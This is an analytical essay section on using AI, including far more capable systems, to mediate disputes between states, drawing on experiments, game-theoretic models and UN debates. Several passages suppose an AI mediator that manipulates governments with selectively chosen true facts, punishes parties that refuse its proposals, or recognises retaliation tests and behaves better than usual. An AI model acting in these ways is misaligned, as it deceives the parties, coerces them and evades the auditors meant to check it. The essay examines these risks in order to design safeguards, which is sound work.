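In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a much smaller effect from covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

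These findings are compatible if persuasion requires people to spend time thinking about the subject. A chatbot that waits for a policy to come up may get few chances to argue about it. Mediation is closer to the open conversation, because the parties have come to discuss their dispute and may do so for hours.

But neither experiment closely resembles mediation. In the open conversation, the AI was plainly trying to change people's minds, while parties expect a mediator to be impartial. This expectation might make them less guarded, but it might also make them angry and unwilling to listen if they felt the mediator was taking sides. Delegations also have advisers and instructions from home, which should make them harder to persuade than someone chatting alone. An experiment could measure the mediator's effect directly by asking parties before and after they talk to it what they expect to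 get without a deal, and comparing their answers with what they would actually get.

Yang and Nyarko cite a 2023 experiment in which a language model reworded one person's messages during a heated political exchange. The other person had a better experience, and neither person changed their views.

### How diplomats use AI

Diplomats have used AI more to collect and sort information than to mediate. In June 2020, for example, the office of the UN envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online about a possible ceasefire and the peace process. Software from the company Remesh helped the envoy's staff see which answers had wide support. The online format let them hear from far more people than they could have met, but human diplomats still ran the negotiations.

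The UN Security Council is now looking at wider uses. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026. Six days later, a Council debate covered how new tools could strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to allAfrica (2026).

At that debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that technology can support dialogue and mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which peace depends. Arcia (2026) reported his remarks for the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina in *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*. Guterres listed useful applications, including predicting food shortages and displacement, finding landmines and evacuating wounded people. In September 2025, he had told the Council that AI could strengthen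 prevention and protection if people used it responsibly, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*.

Guterres also warned that a fake voice message or video could derail a peace process. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace". A mediator might use AI to detect such fakes, but the parties would then have to trust the mediator's system.

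The experiments do not settle whether Guterres is right about human relationships. Bergen and Kraus's students came to trust an AI after a ten-minute conversation, but they had nothing to lose if that trust was misplaced. Algeria was useful in the Tehran hostage crisis because of its contacts there, and writing good proposals does not give a chatbot such contacts.

Arcia reports that Guterres also worried that a few countries and companies hold so much power over AI, because this affects political processes. The same worry applies to an AI mediator whose operator has leverage over the parties.

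### An AI that could penalise refusal

None of these AI mediators could penalise a party for saying no. Yang and Nyarko's experiment came closest to a real settlement, because its terms took effect if both people accepted them. Yang and Nyarko knew of no earlier published study in which a confidential language model had proposed binding terms to two real parties. An experiment that also gave the AI the power to punish would probably be new.

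Researchers could adapt Yang and Nyarko's design, but the AI would sometimes have to propose terms that left one person worse off than the original deal. When people could refuse without penalty, 139 of the 150 accepted what the AI suggested. Adding a penalty could hardly raise this number, and researchers could not tell who had accepted out of fear.

Suppose these proposals cost the buyer 10, 20 or 30 cents of her bonus. In one group, the AI has no power, so a buyer who cares only about money should refuse them all. If some buyers accept anyway, they may be careless or polite, or the AI may have persuaded them. In another group, the AI announces that it will take 25 cents from anyone who refuses. Such a buyer should now accept a loss of 10 or 20 cents but not 30.

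In a third group, everyone knows that the AI can take 60 cents, but it never mentions this. A buyer who thinks there is a one in three chance that the AI will take the money if she refuses expects to lose 20 cents by refusing, so she should accept any proposal that costs her less than 20 cents. Researchers could estimate the strength of this implicit coercion by measuring how large a loss people accept, compared with the group in which the AI has no power.

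Researchers could vary who holds the power to penalize the parties. The AI might decide on the penalty itself, or the company that runs it might decide after reading a report of the talks. In another group, a human mediator could send the same messages. If people gave in more readily to the AI than to the human, the researchers would need to find out whether people thought the AI was more likely to punish them or more likely to be right.

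Privacy might also matter. If the AI were told only that the proposal had failed, and not who had refused it, it could not single out that person for punishment, although it could still punish both people.

Researchers would need to follow people over several rounds and then remove the AI's power, as they would with a human third party. With an AI, they could also easily erase its memory between rounds for some groups and compare how much people disclosed. If people disclosed more when they knew the AI's memory would be erased, the other groups probably held back because they feared how it might later use their answers.

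Ethics rules and budgets would keep the penalties in these experiments small. If participants gave in to a silent AI over a few cents, a government whose exports were at stake would have much more reason to give in. If participants did not give in, that would be weak evidence that a state relying on the mediator for food would also resist.

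## What would change if the mediator were a far more capable AI

No AI far more capable than governments has yet mediated between them, so predictions about such talks are inferred from human mediators, formal models and small experiments with weaker systems. How well this evidence applies depends mostly on who could punish a party for refusing.

### Who holds the power

Suppose the two states in the dam dispute hire an AI from a university that neither of them depends on. The best human comparison is with mediators who had little leverage, such as Ahtisaari in Aceh. He found terms that both sides could accept, but both were already looking for a settlement. An AI without power over the parties could probably find such terms too, but it would also need parties who already wanted to settle. The comparison is weaker on knowledge and persuasion, because Ahtisaari depended largely on what the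 parties chose to tell him, while a far more capable AI might work out what they were hiding and be much better at changing their minds.

If the great power runs the AI, the evidence on powerful human mediators applies fairly directly, because the same government would still control the tariffs. Pressure would probably help get agreements signed, and its benefit would fade if the government lost interest. But a human envoy can follow only a few disputes closely, while copies of an AI could follow all of them. The parties might also send their private messages over the operator's own networks. A company running the AI would be harder to compare with past mediators. It has no army, but it might be able to switch off the computers a ministry depends on, and the rule that voids treaties obtained by force would probably not cover that.

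Human parallels are weakest for an AI that can itself reward and punish the parties. There is some relevant evidence. In the community mediation experiment, mediators were more forceful when they could later decide the case, and in a separate set of cases, war was less likely to resume where UN missions tied benefits to compliance. But the parallel is weak because human mediators need a lot of effort and resources to carry out threats and rewards, and the parties often doubt that they will.

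An AI that could prove it would keep its word might avoid much of this expense. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) gives an example that we can picture as two people choosing between a fast and a slow internet line. Someone alone on the fast line gets 6, and someone alone on the slow line gets 4. If both choose the fast line, each gets 3, and if both choose the slow one, each gets 2. A mediator promises to pay the first person 10 if both choose the fast line, and the second person 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first person now does better on the fast line and the second does better on the slow line, so they choose different lines and the mediator pays nothing.

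The mediator could also give the second person the fast line by swapping the promises, again without paying anything. A mediator that everyone believes can therefore decide who gets the better deal at no expense. This works only for outcomes that the parties would stick to on their own once they reached them. If two states would rather fight than keep an agreement, the AI would have to actually pay or punish them.

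### Choosing the terms

Each state in the dam dispute will accept anything above 40 million a year. Suppose a human mediator knows only that the first state's minimum is between 35 and 50 million. To be sure it agrees, he has to offer it 50. An AI that has worked out the true figure from the state's budget and its officials' remarks can offer 41 and give the other state 59. If the first state believes no better offer is coming, it accepts. It gets 9 million less than the human mediator would have offered, although nobody has threatened it or lied to it.

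Better information could also prevent wars. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model relies on the sides' own reports, so it sometimes has to let two strong sides fight to deter weak sides from claiming to be strong. An AI that could judge strength from satellite images and arms purchases would not need those reports and could make peace every time.

A far more capable AI mediator would still have to decide what a strong side gets when it meets a weak one. The mediator could always give the strong side the 0.7 that side would win by fighting. Or it could propose an equal split three times in four, which the strong side would accept because it could not tell whether its opponent was weak. The table compares these rules with the earlier ones.

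| | Strong side's average share | Weak side's average share | Gain from being strong | Chance of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 80% |
| Mediator that relies on reports | 0.525 | 0.4375 | 0.0875 | 87.5% |
| AI that knows each side's strength and always gives a strong side 0.7 against a weak one | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% |
| AI that knows each side's strength and usually proposes an equal split | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 100% |

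If arms cost 0.1, a side gains by arming when the AI always rewards strength, but not when it usually proposes an equal split. The AI's choice of rule could affect how heavily states arm, and no state could identify the rule from its own case. The last row also assumes that a strong side accepts an equal split when it would do exactly as well by fighting. People in the laboratory often refused such splits.

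Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, considers what happens when the parties have their own AI. If both can see the whole bargaining range, the middle is an obvious place to settle. But he expects large companies to have better tools than their opponents and to take almost all the gain, or to shift the range by making the other side's alternatives worse.

His main example is milder than his argument. Walmart used a chatbot to renegotiate contracts with some suppliers, and 64 per cent of those who took part reached an agreement. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on average, and suppliers could get longer notice before Walmart ended their contracts. However, the suppliers knew the chatbot was bargaining for Walmart, and they might tell a mediator much more.

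### Persuasion without a threat

A very capable AI could persuade a state to lower its demands without saying anything false. Suppose there are ten careful forecasts of the first state's income if the talks fail, five of 45 million and five of 35 million. If the AI shows the state only the low forecasts, the state will settle for 35 million instead of 40 million, the average of all ten.

Crude pressure is easier to notice than a misleading selection of facts. The parents in Texas whose mediator kept telling them they had no chance of winning changed their minds the same evening. A government that has reached a mistaken conclusion from carefully selected facts may never change its mind. It would give its cabinet the same account it gave the mediator and keep the agreement after the talks, so its consent would look genuine by most of the usual signs.

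We can only guess how strong this effect would be on a government with its own advisers. Persuasion can also help the parties, for example if the AI convinces two governments that they cannot both win a war.

Researchers could look for manipulation by checking the AI's forecasts over many disputes. An honest forecaster should be too gloomy about as often as it is too hopeful. But researchers could check the AI's forecasts of what would happen if talks failed only in disputes where talks did fail, and those disputes may be unusual.

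### Yielding without being asked

Governments may come to rely on AI to run power grids, collect taxes and plan their defence. If the company that supplies these services also provides their mediator, they may fear losing the services if they refuse its proposals. Suppose that this loss would cost the first state 200 million a year, and its cabinet sees a 5 per cent chance that a refusal would cause it. The cabinet would give up as much as 10 million a year to avoid the risk, so it would accept 30 million from the dam, even if the company had never considered withdrawing the services.

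Small countries that depend on American trade already face this kind of implicit coercion. A state that loses an export market can spend months looking for other buyers, but a power grid can fail within hours. A state that no longer employs people who can draft a water treaty may also lose the ability to judge a proposal.

States might find it easier to trust an AI mediator not to retaliate than to trust a powerful president. The operator could let each state test a copy of the AI by refusing thousands of its proposals and watching for retaliation. This would be only partly reassuring, because a capable system might recognise the test and behave better than usual, and a human at the company, rather than the AI, might decide to retaliate.

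### Pressure that does not fade

Human mediators often lose interest, as the outside governments at Arusha did within months. American trade pressure did not prevent a second round of fighting between Thailand and Cambodia. An AI has no elections to win, and new crises need not distract it from old ones. It could monitor the dam for fifty years and keep its threat in force throughout.

A state that had accepted 25 million to avoid a 15 million tariff would then keep complying, since breaking the agreement would never leave it better off. This could save many lives, and the long peace might give people a stake in keeping it, as happened when Aceh's former rebels won office. But the agreement's age would not be evidence of consent, because nobody would see whether the state would keep it without the pressure. The terms might also become badly outdated if the river shrank and the AI still punished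 anyone who asked to renegotiate.

This persistence is far from certain, because companies replace their models and governments change their policies. If the operator can redirect the AI, its threats will last only while the operator remains interested.

The essay *Coercive Cooperation* argues for a different way to make peace last. Advanced AI might make it possible to deploy defensive weapons on a huge scale, with strict limits, which others could verify, on what they can do. If each state controlled its own defences, neither would gain by attacking, and an agreement could become self-enforcing. But both states would depend on the mediator for their survival if it controlled the weapons.

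### Legitimacy when the parties cannot check the mediator

The best settlement for the dam might depend on a thirty-year forecast of rainfall and electricity prices that no human expert can follow. The governments would then have to decide whether to accept the AI's role without being able to check its reasoning.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a more extreme arrangement, in which a superintelligent system has binding authority over a limited task, such as verifying that states comply with a treaty. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and evaluates it on six dimensions. Legitimacy requires a justification that citizens can assess. Accountability means that someone can demand explanations and impose consequences, and corrigibility means that people can correct the system or shut it down. Non-domination, a concept from Pettit,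 requires that people can effectively contest what the system does. Subsidiarity limits it to tasks that lower levels of government cannot handle, and resilience means that the rest of the government can still function if it fails.

Rost finds deep problems on four of these dimensions. The arrangement lacks resilience because everything depends on one system, though several systems that check each other might help. It strains subsidiarity because legislatures would keep giving a successful system more to do, especially in a crisis, though independent courts could enforce its limits. Rost thinks the other two problems, legitimacy and non-domination, require new political theory, not just better institutions. By contrast, Rost thinks technical progress could in principle solve accountability and corrigibility problems.

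The legitimacy problem depends on whether the mediator's reasoning is hidden or is beyond people's understanding. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. People could have understood the method if the company had published it. They might be unable to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even if all of it were published.

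People could instead judge the system by its results, as patients judge a surgeon, but Rost replies that a far more capable system could influence the measures they use, and that nobody else might be able to estimate what would have happened without it. Several safeguards could also fail together. When a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and replace its leaders. If they cannot judge the AI's performance at all, its explanations, their questions and their sanctions all become less useful.

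Rost considers the objection that this result is circular, since the framework requires citizens to understand and control a system that is by definition beyond them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results in the same framework. That shows the framework can distinguish between institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the finding on non-domination in particular follows almost directly from assuming a system that no human institution can match.

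These problems are less severe for a mediator, because the parties can refuse. The first state can see that an offer of 50 million is more than 40 million without understanding how the AI arrived at it. A good settlement can also be hard to find but easy to check. The states could make checking easier by replacing a thirty-year forecast with a rule that divides each year's actual income, or by agreeing to a two-year trial.

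But this protection works only if the parties can safely refuse. If the operator or the AI can punish them for refusing, the mediator has something close to the authority that Rost examines, and calling it a mediator does not make it more legitimate.

### The operator's interests and shared biases

The company or government that runs an AI mediator might want Congo's cobalt, even though the AI itself has no use for it. The operator could instruct the AI to favour settlements that give the operator cheap electricity, or train it on examples that have the same effect without any written instruction. The operator could also bias the AI unintentionally. If the training data came mostly from one country's diplomats, the AI might treat that country's idea of a reasonable compromise as the normal one.

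Changing mediators would not help much if they all shared the same bias. Suppose three AI mediators each misjudge a certain kind of dispute 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.8 per cent of cases, but if they always make the same mistakes, that figure rises to 20 per cent and their agreement will give the parties false confidence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions that had since been resolved. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Similar training data and methods may explain this.

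These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If two excellent forecasters each give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both made a large error in the same direction, although neither copied the other or reasoned badly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare.

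Mistakes shared by AI mediators could be especially harmful to people whom the models understand poorly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research finding that systems built from the same components tend to exclude the same individuals. If every available mediator misreads a small language group's demands, the group cannot solve the problem by switching mediators.

### The case for an AI mediator

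A mediator with no territorial or mineral interests would be an improvement on many great powers, but it would still need the right goals. An AI could acquire unwanted aims in training, such as preferring any agreement to none, and these would be harder to guess than a government's interest in copper.

The parties could also examine an AI in ways that no human diplomat would allow. They could read its instructions before the talks, and an auditor could run the same dispute a thousand times with the countries' names swapped. If the first state got 48 million under its own name but 52 million under its neighbour's, the auditor would have found a bias. Such tests might also make the AI's promise to walk out more believable than a human mediator's.

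Confidentiality could improve too. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who must describe an invention to sell it but fears that the buyer will then use it without paying. It proposes that AI agents negotiate on secure hardware that isolates their data even from the computer's owner. If they reach no deal, the hardware deletes everything, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes, so the buyer learns nothing. In the same way, a small state could disclose the least it would accept without revealing it to the great power whose computers host the talks.

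Hardware that can prove which program ran already exists, though it cannot prove that the program was fair. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), the hardware reduces the performance of some widely used AI chips by no more than 7 per cent, but researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, for example by timing how a program uses memory. A great power's intelligence service might find other ways.

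The lower cost of an AI mediator may matter most to weak parties. A poor government or rebel group that cannot afford a team of lawyers might get expert help cheaply, and two small states might no longer need a great power to host their talks.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI delegates that would learn what each party wants and negotiate through a neutral system that both sides trust with confidential information. Another system would check whether the parties were keeping an agreement by reading one side's secret records, answering only the questions both sides had agreed on, and then deleting the data. If this worked, it could replace some of the pressure that now holds agreements together, because each side could see the other complying, as monitors allowed in Aceh.

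Forethought cautions that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations is not yet possible, and that companies or coup plotters could use the same tools to conspire. It also proposes cheap AI arbitration. The arbitrator should be a separate system from the mediator, because otherwise the parties would be confiding in a system that may later rule against them.

### Power that the parties lend

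The parties might want a mediator with some power, as long as they decide how much. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a mediator that can act for parties that ask it to, but cannot force anyone to do anything. It follows a plan that it cannot change later.

We can picture an example from Tennenholtz as a conflict between two states, each with an army. Each state gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1. A mediator then offers to command both armies. If both states accept, it holds both armies back. If only one accepts, the mediator attacks with that state's army.

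A state that expects the other to accept now gets 4 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so both accept, an outcome called a mediated equilibrium. Unlike a tariff threat, the mediator's offer does not make refusal worse, because a state that refuses still gets the 1 it would have got without the offer.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on six language models in four games of this type. The models proposed plans for a mediator, voted on them and then decided whether to let the winning mediator act for them. The average score rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Contracts that let the models pay each other did slightly better, at 0.80. In a simulation where successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones, the score with mediation reached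 1.00.

Some of the weaker models often failed to use a mediator that would have helped them, and GPT-4o averaged only 0.24. Refusal by everyone also remains stable, because a state gains nothing by accepting alone. Governments, in addition, rarely know each other's payoffs exactly and would be reluctant to hand over an army. The two states in the dam dispute could more easily let the AI control the dam's gates and the account that receives the income.

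The protection for those who refuse can disappear when there are more than two parties. If two states hand over control and a third does not, the mediator could use the first two to punish the third. The mediator's published plan would have to rule this out. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, as Tewolde and colleagues warn in discussing collusion. For example, two upstream states might share the river perfectly between themselves but leave no water for a country downstream.

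### What the safeguards prevent and what they cost

Most of the dangers above become smaller if a party can leave the talks without losing anything. This requires someone else to protect what the party might lose. For example, before the talks start, the great power could fix its tariffs by treaty for ten years, and the company that runs the power grid could give an independent body everything needed to keep the grid running.

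A rule that lets either side leave the talks without penalty will allow some wars to continue, because two overconfident sides may settle only if refusing is penalized. It also lets them stall with little consequence. An exception for mass killing seems justified, but whoever can declare the exception gains much of the power that the rule was supposed to remove.

Separating the mediator from the enforcer protects parties that cannot get such guarantees. The AI would tell the enforcing great power only that the talks had failed, which would make it harder to single out the state that refused. But the great power then could not act on what the AI knows about who is sabotaging the peace. Duursma found that African and outside mediators did best when they coordinated, so complete separation may prevent some agreements.

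Being able to choose among mediators limits what any operator can take for itself. If one AI proposes 41 million for each state and 18 million for its operator, the states can hire another that takes less. But they may spend months arguing over which to hire, and each may abandon any mediator that asks it for a concession. In Kenya, Annan made progress partly because he had persuaded other governments not to start rival talks. The states could avoid switching mediators mid-talks by choosing freely at the start and then keeping the same one for a fixed period. They would also need mediators that do not all run on the same model.

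Independent advisers are the best protection against selective facts and one-sided proposals. An adviser working for the first state could find the five forecasts that the mediator left out, or point out that 41 million is close to the worst deal the state would accept. Even an adviser less capable than the mediator might manage this, because checking a claim is often easier than producing it.

Some negotiators already use AI this way. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026), Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy, said in November 2026 that he used it to analyse draft peace agreements with Ukraine and that one could ask it how to make a text better reflect Russia's position. Such advisers may also make the parties more stubborn by supplying better arguments for every demand. If only the richer side can afford a good adviser, the gap between the parties grows, so someone may have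 to pay for the poorer side's adviser.

A duty of confidence would forbid the AI to share or reuse what a party tells it, and secure hardware could help enforce this. A weak state could then admit its weakness without having the admission used against it in the next dispute. However, secrecy also hides favouritism, because nobody outside the talks can see why the AI proposed particular terms. An auditor who inspected sealed records years later could catch some of this, but anyone given access to the records could leak them. The duty would also do little to limit what the AI or its operator can infer from public information.

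A delay between the final draft and the signature gives advisers time to study the terms and lets the effect of a long, persuasive session wear off. But during a war, thousands of people can die in a thirty-day delay, and an army may use the time to seize more land. The mediator could seek an immediate ceasefire and apply the delay only to the permanent terms. A delay still does not help a state that is afraid of losing its power grid, because it will be just as afraid a month later.

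Public ratification makes it harder to settle a dispute by frightening or misleading a few leaders. But voters may reject a good agreement, and the parties must publish compromises they would prefer to keep quiet. A vote also protects less if the public gets its information from the AI that wrote the agreement, so voters would need independent advice as much as their governments do.
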